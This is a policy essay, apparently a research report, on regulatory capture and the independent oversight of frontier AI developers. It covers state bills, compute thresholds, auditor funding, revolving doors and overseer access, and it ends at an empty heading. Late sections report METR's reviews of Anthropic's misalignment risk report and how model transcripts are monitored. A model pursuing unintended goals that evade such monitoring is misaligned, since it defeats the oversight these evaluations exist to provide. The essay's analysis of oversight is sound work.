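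The leading AI developers have a motive to shape the laws that will govern them. According to the R Street Institute, five or six companies have taken turns in the lead, with another ten close behind, and prices for models of a given quality have fallen by about 80 percent since 2023. In such a market, a leading developer could gain more from a law that slowed its rivals than from another small improvement to its own model. Large companies also already have lobbyists, which gives them an advantage over companies that have not been founded yet.

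A motive is only part of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. The test requires evidence that the companies intended the result, while the R Street Institute argues that the result is the same whether or not they did. The Institute also recognises that companies may join the debate because they expect harsher laws if they stay out, which makes their support weak evidence of capture.

Amodei's best reply is that several of his proposals would burden the company furthest ahead. Anthropic has also begun to apply some of them to itself. It has started working with embedded evaluators, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the company already observes a 14-day version of the speed limit. A company that only wanted to burden its competitors would have no reason to adopt them first. Amodei acknowledges a tension in the strategy, because leading gives Anthropic more influence over other companies'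 safety practices but also speeds up the whole field.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) responds to an earlier version of the plan by pointing out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. Karpf agrees that competition between the companies is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. This objection applies even if Amodei is sincere.

Whether a speed limit would protect the leading AI developer depends on how Congress wrote it. Suppose the leader and its nearest rival take equally long to build each generation of models, and the rival is 100 days behind. If both have to wait an extra 75 days before using a new model to build the next one, the rival stays 100 days behind. If the wait applies only to a model stronger than any that already exists, only the leader has to wait, and its lead shrinks to 25 days. If Anthropic were ahead, the first rule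 would preserve its lead and the second would reduce it. Which rule the company supports once there is a bill would therefore be a test of the capture charge.

Accusations of capture can be self-interested too, as Wei and colleagues point out about corporate critics of AI regulation. Sacks has invested in technology start-ups for many years, and start-ups would gain from looser rules. His argument about start-ups could still be right, and readers can check it by working out which companies the rules would cover.

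### Whom the thresholds cover

Most frontier AI laws use the amount of computing needed to train a model to decide which models they cover. A common estimate is

training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens of training data.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on 17 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) takes about 10²⁵ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above that level poses a "systemic risk", and Sacks reported that Anthropic's draft used the same threshold. California and New York set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times as many, and apply their main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

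Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, which is above the EU's threshold and below California's. The next table applies both sets of thresholds to four imaginary developers that sell in Europe and the United States.

| Developer | Largest model trained (operations) | Annual revenue | Above the EU's line? | Main duties in California and New York? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
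| Established leader | 5 × 10²⁶ | $20 billion | Yes | Yes |
| Well-funded newcomer | 2 × 10²⁶ | $20 million | Yes | No |
| Smaller start-up | 2 × 10²⁵ | $50 million | Yes | No |
| Software firm that uses other companies' models | None | $5 billion | No | No |

The $500 million test makes the state laws a poor fit for the theory that leading developers use regulation to keep out newcomers. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic all have to meet the main duties, while a start-up can ignore most of them until it is a large business. But the test also leaves a safety gap, because the newcomer in the table could release a model as dangerous as the leader's with far fewer obligations. California still applies some lighter duties to any developer that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations.

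Sacks has a stronger case against the lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The Center for a New American Security's cost projection for 10²⁶ models implies that the cost of a 10²⁵ model would fall from about $15.5 million in 2024 to $3.1 million in 2029, which many start-ups could afford. A law that relied on this threshold alone would cover more and more small companies, even if their models were no longer close to the frontier. Adding a revenue test or raising the threshold over time would solve much of this problem, so the objection is a reason to change the threshold and does not weaken the case for regulating the largest developers.

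Sacks and the safety advocates accuse the same draft of opposite faults, but both could be right, because a law can raise barriers for small firms and still be too weak to control big ones. A low threshold with modest duties could be a nuisance for a start-up but easy for a large developer to meet. That developer would also gain most from a rule that made its models hard to block.

### How three state bills changed

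The drafts of the state bills show more clearly what companies gained. California's SB 1047 lost its clause on cheaper models of similar performance, along with other provisions.

| Bill | Earlier version | Later version | Who wanted the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | A new state division to oversee frontier models | No division, though a board remained | Anthropic asked for it |
| SB 1047 | State could seek penalties for unsafe practices before any harm | Penalties mainly after harm or an imminent threat | Anthropic asked for it |
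| SB 53 | Annual independent audits from 2030 | No audits | Unclear; industry groups opposed the bill |
| SB 53 | All duties based on computing power | Main duties only above $500 million in revenue | Unclear; start-ups gained most |
| RAISE Act | No release of a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No such ban | Governor Hochul, after industry lobbying |
| RAISE Act | Fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | Governor Hochul, after industry lobbying |

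The record is clearest for SB 1047, where Anthropic had a large influence on the text. It set out its requests in a public letter in July 2024, and legislators adopted many of them in August. Amodei then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta, which wanted no bill at all, still opposed the amended version, and Newsom vetoed it in September.

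Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, followed it in 2025 with SB 53, which relied mainly on transparency. The legislature removed the bill's audit requirement in September, shortly before Anthropic endorsed the bill, but the timing does not show that Anthropic asked for the change. In August, OpenAI had urged Newsom to let companies comply with California's rules by meeting federal or European ones. The final law allows something similar in one area, incident reporting, where the state can accept federal rules in place of its own.

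New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it in December. She first proposed replacing most of the bill with language from California's law. The final agreement reduced the penalties companies face, but legislators kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California. The agreement also added a new oversight office in the state's financial regulator.

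### Influence through the absence of law

A company may get most of what it wants if no law passes. Wei and colleagues heard from one interviewee that trade associations generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI. They also report that many companies that favour regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Blocking a bill is harder to detect than winning a favourable clause, because researchers have no final law to compare with earlier drafts.

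Congress had passed no major frontier AI law by December 2026. Lobbying is one possible reason, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, points to another, which is that Republicans controlled Congress and most followed President Trump in dismissing calls for regulation. The Democratic majorities that take over in January 2027 will partly test these explanations. If bills still fail when the leaders of both chambers want them, the industry's influence becomes a more likely explanation, though a presidential veto could also block them.

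Preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws, is easier to study because it removes existing rules. A bipartisan draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have preempted state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The version they introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act, would set standards for the independent evaluators who assess developers, which is why Hashim prefers it to Anthropic's draft. A single national rule can be cheaper to follow and just as strict, so preemption is a warning sign of capture mainly when the federal law is weaker than the state laws it replaces.

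Companies do not always get the laws they want. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill, although several large technology companies had supported the idea.

Dickinson would not see the lack of an AI law as a failure, since general law already applies to AI companies. Specialised rules can also become so hard to amend that agencies stop updating them. This is a serious argument against a rigid statute, including one like Anthropic's draft. It is less persuasive for catastrophic risks, because a lawsuit comes after the harm and a company that caused a disaster might not have enough money to pay for the damage.

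### Do the changes meet the capture test?

Suppose the public interest in these laws is to reduce the risk of severe harm from AI at a reasonable cost. Opponents can dispute that definition, but it is specific enough for evidence to count for or against a change to the laws.

Anthropic wrote its draft and took it to Congress, which shows action and intent, but the draft does not yet meet the test because no policy has changed. Anthropic's letter on SB 1047 also shows intent, and the legislature made the changes the company had asked for. But Newsom vetoed the bill, so the weakened text never took effect. The veto suited the bill's other opponents, though Newsom said he vetoed it because it regulated models based on their size and not on how people used them.

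Removing audits from SB 53, which is now in force, moved the law towards the industry's interest. Nobody has shown who caused the removal. Wiener may have given up the audits to avoid another veto. That would be an indirect effect of the industry's opposition in 2024, and it would be very hard to prove.

New York's RAISE Act comes closest to a case of capture. Companies lobbied for a weaker bill, and the final law has much lower fines and no longer forbids releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. But Governor Hochul could also have wanted to match California's law so that developers faced similar rules in both states. To settle the question, researchers would need her office's records of who proposed each change and what reasons officials gave. Even if companies caused the changes, the capture would be weak, because New York still has more oversight of frontier developers than it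 had before the Act.

To count as capture, industry influence also has to last. Illinois enacted its audit requirement in July 2026, ten months after California's legislature dropped one. Even if companies got the audits removed in California, they could not keep a similar requirement out of the Illinois law. A federal law that overrode the Illinois audits without replacing them would be a much larger victory for the industry.

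## Who should pay for AI oversight, and who should choose the auditors?

An overseer's independence depends more on whether the companies it oversees can control its funding than on where the funding comes from. An industry can pay for its own oversight with much less risk if no company can choose its inspector, set the fee or stop paying after a bad report. The best evidence for this comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in India. Several plans for auditing frontier AI developers still leave the developers with at least one of these three powers.

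### Four ways to pay

| Who pays | Incentive for the overseer | Main danger | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxpayers | Its budget does not depend on any company | Legislators can cut the budget, with or without lobbying | UK AI Security Institute |
| The whole industry, through a compulsory levy | It receives the money whatever it reports | Companies bargain over the size of the levy and the conditions attached to it | US brokerage regulation |
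| Each company, per inspection | Its income rises with the number of inspections | Companies avoid inspections, and income falls when business is slow | The 8-cent fee that Roosevelt wanted in 1906 |
| Each company, by hiring its own auditor | It keeps clients by pleasing them | Auditors write favourable reports | Credit ratings |

American drug regulation shows how companies can gain influence through a levy they have to pay. Since 1992 drug companies have paid the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) annual charges and a fee for each application. A company that dislikes a decision can't withhold the money. But Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates with the industry over the agency's targets, including deadlines for reviewing drugs. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely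 to have safety problems later. The FDA disputed their data. If Carpenter and his colleagues were right, the deadlines did more harm than the FDA's reliance on industry money.

Charging a fee for each inspection would work badly for AI. If a developer had to pay $5 million for every new model it submitted, it would have a reason to describe a new model as an update to an old one.

An auditor whom the company hires has a more direct conflict of interest. Hiding a bad result pays when

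(chance that honesty loses the client) × (future profit from the client) > (chance of being caught) × (cost of being caught).

Suppose an auditor who reports honestly has a 60 percent chance of losing a client worth $5 million in future profit, an expected loss of $3 million. If a false report has a 5 percent chance of discovery, and discovery would cost the auditor $20 million, the expected cost of lying is only $1 million. Re-checking one report in five would raise that to at least $4 million, making lying more costly than honesty. If someone other than the client assigned the auditor, and the client could not dismiss it, most of the $3 million expected loss from honesty would disappear.

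### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons and measure the pollution. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

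Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator. They took 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly placed about half in a treatment group. The rest went on hiring their own auditors. For the treatment group, the researchers made four changes over two years:

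- They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- They paid auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees.
- Independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

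The colleges also re-checked some factories in the control group without warning the auditors, and found that auditors there had falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the legal limit. The table compares the auditors' and colleges' measurements of particles from boiler chimneys at control factories.

| Reading | Auditors' reports | Independent re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Above the legal limit | 7 percent | 59 percent |
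| Just below it (75 to 100 percent of the limit) | 73 percent | 19 percent |

Without the re-checks, the cluster of reports just below the limit could have meant that factories were cleaning up only as much as the law required, or that officials under the industry's influence had set the limit at a level factories could barely meet. Duflo and colleagues rejected both explanations because the true readings from the re-checks showed no such cluster.

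In the treatment group, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 percent of readings. Some audit firms worked for factories in both groups at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at the treatment factories. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

About six months after the last audits, factories in the treatment group also polluted less than those in the control group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. If readings followed a bell curve, a drop of that size would move a factory from the middle of the range to a level cleaner than about 58 percent of the others. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

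The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment, central payment, re-checks or accuracy bonuses each contributed. The auditors' pay also nearly doubled, which may have had an effect. Duflo and colleagues found some non-experimental evidence that the bonuses helped in the second year. They also argue that the parts depend on each other: an assigned auditor who faces no re-checks can take a bribe, and re-checks do less if factories still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency still wins business. The argument is plausible, but testing it would require trying the parts separately.

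The experiment also does not show whether industry or taxpayers should fund the pool, because the researchers raised the money themselves. Honest reports may have reduced pollution only because the regulator was willing to act on them. In the year before the study, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about one factory in ten.

The same system would be harder to run for frontier AI than for pollution. Two laboratories can measure smoke from the same chimney and get similar numbers, but two competent teams may disagree about whether a model could help someone build a weapon, so re-checks would have to allow for honest differences. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year. If AI had only three qualified auditors and five developers, random assignment would repeatedly pair the same companies, and an auditor might go easy on a developer it expected to meet again. Central payment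 and re-checks would still work with so few companies.

### Credit ratings

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors used to buy the ratings by subscription, but since the early 1970s the companies issuing the bonds have mostly paid for them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, agencies gave top ratings to thousands of securities built from risky mortgages. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's later downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006.

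That figure alone does not show that the issuers' payments were to blame, since a housing crash that few people expected would also have led to downgrades. Two 2011 studies cited by Duflo and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of the money. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings was wider where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang compared two teams within a single agency. The surveillance team, which had less to do with winning business, judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team that issued the ratings, and the difference between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades.

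Reformers have mostly changed how issuers pay rating agencies, while still letting issuers choose the agency. Agencies often gave an issuer a preliminary opinion and earned their full fee only if the issuer then hired them. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the main agencies to charge for this early work. That reduced the reward for a flattering first opinion, but an issuer could still take its next bond to another agency. In 2010 the Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to rate complex securities, much as the Gujarat researchers assigned auditors. The final law only told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, to study the idea, and the SEC never adopted it.

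### FINRA and Hassabis's proposal

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is the self-regulatory organisation for American brokerage firms. It writes rules for them, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. Its members fund it through fees based on their revenue, staff and trades. Most brokerages that deal with the public have to belong, so a firm that dislikes an inspection cannot leave and stop paying. The SEC has to approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

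FINRA's board must have more public members than industry members. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn that this is not a complete safeguard, because public members can acquire conflicts of interest too (*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Council on Foreign Relations, 2026).

FINRA's best-known failure was missing Bernard Madoff's fraud, but the case is poor evidence that industry funding was the cause. FINRA and its predecessor examined Madoff's brokerage for years without discovering the fraud. This looks like capture because Madoff had once been a vice chairman of the predecessor, but much of the fraud was in an investment advisory business outside FINRA's authority. The SEC had authority over that business and also missed the fraud, despite several investigations.

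On July 14, 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for frontier AI. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous abilities in cyberattacks, biology and deception. Taking part would be voluntary at first, then required for releasing a model in the United States once the process had been shown to work. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes Hassabis as writing that funding would "likely mostly come from industry", because the body would need world-class staff and a lot of computing power.

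The voluntary period would be the riskiest part of this plan. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, while an AI body might have five. Suppose the AI body cost $200 million a year and members paid in proportion to revenue. A developer with 45 percent of the members' revenue would pay $90 million. If that developer could leave after a bad test result, the body would have to choose between softening its judgement and losing almost half its budget. A compulsory levy would remove that threat, though the developer could still lobby for a lower one.

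### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since planned a body of their own, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that the three companies were working together on Hassabis's idea. Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027.

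*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies' proposed body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies had not yet decided what enforcement powers it would have.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes the failure to opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The White House then told the three developers to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more. So the lack of a government supervisor is weak evidence that they were trying to avoid one.

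It is still the plan's most serious weakness. FINRA has mandatory membership and SEC supervision, and the planned authority would have neither protection. Its power to certify auditors could also bring back the incentive that corrupted audits in Gujarat. An auditor that failed a Google model would need its certificate from a body that Google helped to fund. A board with a public majority would reduce this danger, especially if developers had no vote on certificates.

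The plan also worries smaller companies. According to The Straits Times, Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. 李 describes similar fears that the authority would become a barrier to entry, particularly for developers who publish their models for anyone to download. While membership is voluntary, the standards bind only the companies that join, so it will be hard to use them to shut anyone out, and lenient standards are the bigger risk. If the government later required certification to sell a model, standards that suited the three founders could also exclude their competitors.

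In October President Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new AI task force (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Clayton may allow industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security, according to Daws (*CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, 2026). When he ran the SEC from 2017 to 2020, he oversaw FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory organisation. CFR's *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026) argues that self-regulation can work if the government and other interested groups take part.

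### The White House pledge

On September 29, 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and the president of OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

- internal controls on what models can do and whether they behave as intended;
- an internal team that checks those controls;
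- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives the auditors' reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu (2026) summarises its terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Mascellino mentions no rule about who chooses or pays the external auditor, so each company can presumably hire its own.

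The board committee could help if it hired the auditor instead of leaving the choice to managers. American public companies already do this for their financial audits. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave the choice of auditor to a committee of independent directors. It also created an outside body, funded by a compulsory levy on companies, to inspect the auditors. But the company still pays the auditor, and directors also want to avoid a report that would lower the share price. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the SEC also wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but the law did not require it.

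### Illinois and New York

Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. Laws that require audits normally leave the company to choose and pay its auditor, as Gujarat's did. In September 2026, two months after Illinois enacted its law, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* said that AI safety claims rested entirely on companies' own tests or on outside assessors the companies selected. If Illinois lets developers hire their own auditors, the auditors will still have a reason to please their clients.

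An independence rule can bar auditors who own shares in the developer or sell it other services, but an auditor the developer hires will still want next year's contract. The state could collect the fees itself and assign auditors from an approved list. If that proved too difficult before 2028, the state could start by paying a second team to repeat a random sample of each auditor's tests, which would give auditors a reason to be careful even if developers still hired them.

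New York relies on a public office instead of private auditors to oversee large AI developers. The office is part of the state's Department of Financial Services, which recovers its running costs from the banks and insurers it supervises. The RAISE Act likewise lets the office charge large developers the cost of overseeing them. Developers cannot choose another overseer or refuse to pay, so this arrangement is safer than letting companies hire their own auditors.

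New York's levy has its own weakness because very few developers will pay it. If the office cost $10 million a year and five developers paid equal shares, each would pay $2 million, which is trivial for a company with $10 billion in revenue. But the five could easily join together to argue that the office was too expensive. A law that fixed the office's minimum budget for several years at a time would protect it better.

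### Two plans for independent auditing

Nguyen and colleagues propose splitting oversight into three parts and funding each differently. Money from outside the industry would pay for the standards that define a "safe" or properly "tested" model. AI companies would pay for shared testing tools, possibly through MLCommons, an engineering organisation that runs AI benchmarks. Institutions with a record of public-interest work would carry out the evaluations. For example, the RAND Corporation, a research institute with long experience of classified work, could be paired with the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group. Developers would commit funding for several years and link that commitment to access to their models, so that they could not quietly withdraw either.

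Keeping industry money away from the standards is the best idea in this plan. A developer that could influence the definition of a safe model would have less need to influence an auditor. But the plan does not identify who would provide the outside money. Taxpayers or charities could, but Congress might refuse, and some donors made their fortunes from technology shares. Testing tools are also less neutral than the plan implies. If the companies that pay for them build good tests for cyberattacks and poor ones for deception, evaluators will find more problems with cyberattacks than with deception, whoever employs them.

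The Federation of American Scientists plan is closer to the Gujarat experiment. Congress would create a federal clearinghouse to accredit and oversee auditing firms. Developers that opted in would pay fees to support the system. Because the clearinghouse would assign their auditors, developers could not shop for a lenient one, and auditors would not have to compete for their favour.

The plan's weak point is that developers could stay out if they expected a bad report, or leave after receiving one. Accreditation would not solve the problem either, because Gujarat's auditors had certificates too. The plan would work better alongside a law like Illinois's, if the state accepted only audits that the clearinghouse had assigned. It would also need money for re-checks, which are easy to cut from a budget because the problems they would have found go unnoticed.

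### Competing private regulators

Another proposal would replace the single overseer with several. In 2019 Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. A government would decide what results it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to buy regulation from one of these firms, which would compete on price and on their methods of checking AI systems. The government would take away the licence of any regulator that failed to achieve the required results.

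Private regulators could suit a fast-changing technology because they could pay the salaries that experts command and change their methods without waiting for a legislature. They might also be harder for a president to control. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues for independent standard-setting and auditing over a regulator that the White House controls, but doesn't propose competing regulators. Under a voluntary version in SB 813, a California bill from 2025, developers certified by a private body would have received some protection in lawsuits.

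Critics answer that developers would choose the most lenient regulator. The credit rating industry offers evidence for this, because rating agencies already compete for customers and the SEC has officially recognized some of them since 1975. In a 2011 study, the economists Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that as a third agency, Fitch, took business from Moody's and Standard & Poor's, the two older agencies' ratings became more generous and predicted defaults less well. Competition seems to have made their ratings less useful to investors.

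Defenders can reply that rating agencies rarely faced a government that measured their results and withdrew licences from the worst. That is a fair distinction, and competing regulators might work for harms that are common enough to measure, such as fraud or leaks of personal data. Measuring results helps less with catastrophes, because a lenient regulator could go ten years without one by luck. To judge regulators, the government would need its own experts to repeat some of their tests, as the Gujarat researchers did. Assigning developers to regulators at random would stop them from shopping for leniency, but it would also remove most of the competition that is supposed to make the market work.

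## How can an AI overseer get expertise and access without depending on developers?

Even with secure funding, an overseer can do little if it cannot understand a frontier model or get permission to examine one. Many of the people with the right skills work for developers, and developers hold nearly all the evidence. Research on other agencies suggests that an overseer can hire people who may later join the industry, as long as the industry wants them for their skill and not for past favours. Access is harder, because outside evaluators in the United States still mostly see what a developer agrees to show them.

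### Commissioners, patent examiners and securities lawyers

*The Life Cycle of Regulatory Commissioners* (1981), by the economist Ross Eckert, traced the careers of commissioners at the ICC, the Civil Aeronautics Board and the Federal Communications Commission. About one in five had held a job connected with the regulated industry before appointment, and about half took one afterwards. So at least about 30% of commissioners first went to work for the industry after regulating it.

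A commissioner who hopes for a job with a railroad has a reason not to annoy railroads. But many commissioners arrived as novices and gained their expertise on the job, and the companies they regulated were the obvious employers for them afterward. Career histories alone are not enough to tell which of these explains why commissioners joined the industry, because they do not show whether those who left for it had voted differently from the rest.

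*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) compares the decisions of examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office with their later careers. Examiners decide whether an invention deserves a patent and how much the patent should cover. They granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them, and were also lenient towards other firms that might have hired them.

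The patents in question were broader and, judged by how often later patents cited them, lower in quality, which suggests that examiners were not simply joining firms whose inventions they admired. Better inventions also would not explain why the leniency was strongest in years when firms were hiring examiners.

At the SEC, by contrast, the prospect of jobs at private law firms seems to have strengthened enforcement on the whole. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) followed 336 SEC trial lawyers through 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts. They also found some signs that lawyers went easy on defendants to win those jobs.

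The difference probably comes from what future employers want and can see. A law firm wants litigators who win, and an SEC lawyer can show that skill by fighting hard in open court. A firm that applies for patents mainly sees whether an examiner approves them.

The SEC result has a serious gap. Michael Smallberg, an investigator at the Project On Government Oversight, told The New York Times that the study covered only lawyers involved in litigation, while former employees often contact the agency long before a case gets that far. An SEC lawyer could help a company much more by never bringing the case. *Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) calls the research on SEC staff inconclusive.

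Someone who tests AI models is closer to the SEC's litigators, because finding a flaw the developer missed is good evidence of skill. An official who decides whether a model is safe enough to release is closer to a patent examiner. An overseer could therefore let testers move in and out of the industry fairly freely and put stricter limits on the few officials who make final decisions.

### Cooling-off rules, pay and rotation

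A cooling-off rule makes officials wait before they take certain jobs or contact their old agency. This reduces the value of a future job but rarely eliminates it. Suppose an official expects to earn an extra $500,000 a year by working at a developer for ten years. A one-year ban would cost the official $500,000 of that $5 million, leaving 90 percent of the financial incentive.

Many rules are weaker than that because they restrict only some of the work a former official can do. When Robert Khuzami, a former head of enforcement at the SEC, joined the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, he could not appear before the agency for a year, but he could still advise the firm and its clients behind the scenes (POGO, *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm*).

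A longer ban would discourage favours more but would also put off good candidates, especially in AI, where a researcher's knowledge could be badly out of date after two years away from frontier models. A ban covering only the developer an official had overseen would be easier to accept. But the patent examiners were lenient towards prospective employers in general, so a narrow ban might not stop an official from trying to please the whole industry.

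Raising agency pay can also narrow the gap with developer pay. If a developer pays $1 million and an agency pays $250,000, raising the agency's salary to $400,000 closes only a fifth of the gap. For 50 experts, the raise would cost $7.5 million a year, which is cheap for a government. It might be enough for people who already want to do public work, but it would not help much with an official who cares mainly about money.

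Moving inspectors to a different company every few years limits the loyalties they can develop, but it does less to counter the influence of possible future pay from the industry. Inspectors also lose detailed knowledge of how a company works when they leave it. Rotation would be harder in AI because there are so few frontier developers.

### Too much information

Experts also need usable evidence. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010), by the legal scholar Wendy Wagner, describes how companies can overwhelm an agency with information. The law sets no general limit on how much a company can submit, but a court may strike down a rule if officials ignored an important objection in the comments they received. Officials therefore have to work through thousands of technical pages to avoid missing such an objection. Groups with little money drop out, and officials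 end up dealing mostly with the industry.

Wagner and two colleagues later studied 90 federal rules on toxic air pollution and found that public interest groups had commented on fewer than half of them. That fits the theory, but it does not show that companies set out to exhaust anyone, since people acting in good faith can also write long comments on a complicated rule.

AI evaluators have far more to review. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through about 481 million transcripts, the records of what its models did in tests, training and other work. Someone reading one a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 4,000 years to finish. Anthropic picked out 9.2 million with an automated scan, then had Claude review them.

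An outside evaluator would need similar tools, and would again depend on the developer if the developer supplied them. Random samples help with common problems. If a problem occurs in one transcript in 10,000, a random sample of 30,000 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one case. But a sample that size would almost certainly miss a handful of incidents among 481 million transcripts. An overseer therefore needs its own search tools and the right to run them on the full records. It could also require the developer to state which evidence its safety case depends on and which evidence points the other way, and penalize it for omitting anything important.

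### Voluntary access and access by law

Voluntary access can be extensive. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of AI agents used inside their companies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, describes the study in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. But such a study covers only the companies that agree to it, and a company with something to hide has the most reason to refuse.

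The EU AI Office, by contrast, has a legal right to examine models, including their source code. That right may not work in practice, as the ICC's early difficulty in compelling testimony shows. Officials may also learn less from a company that hands over only what the law requires than from one that wants to cooperate. The best arrangement is probably a legal minimum of access, with developers free to offer more.

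| Overseer | Why the company gives access | What the overseer can see | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, review of October 2026 | It agreed to | The company's internal risk report | Company could veto or redact |
| METR, working inside Anthropic | It agreed to | Internal data, tools and staff | No company veto, but it can redact |
| EU AI Office | The law requires it | Documents and models, including source code | The authorities, within confidentiality rules |
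| US nuclear resident inspectors | The law requires it | The plant, with the access regular employees have | The regulator, within security and secrecy rules |

### METR's October review

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report arguing that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, in which a model pursues goals that people did not intend. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as fairly lightweight.

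METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It had less confidence in Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

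Anthropic set the terms of METR's review and could redact any part of it or prevent its publication. It did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions after hearing the company's comments. The criticism in the review is good evidence that METR was not simply trying to please Anthropic. But a veto can affect what reviewers write even if the company never uses it, and the public might never have heard of a review that Anthropic blocked.

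METR had been just as direct in an earlier review, in May. METR (2026) agreed that one of Anthropic's models was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found the company's evidence inadequate. Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR based its conclusion partly on its own tests of the model, which it could not have run without its own technical expertise.

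### Evaluators inside the laboratories

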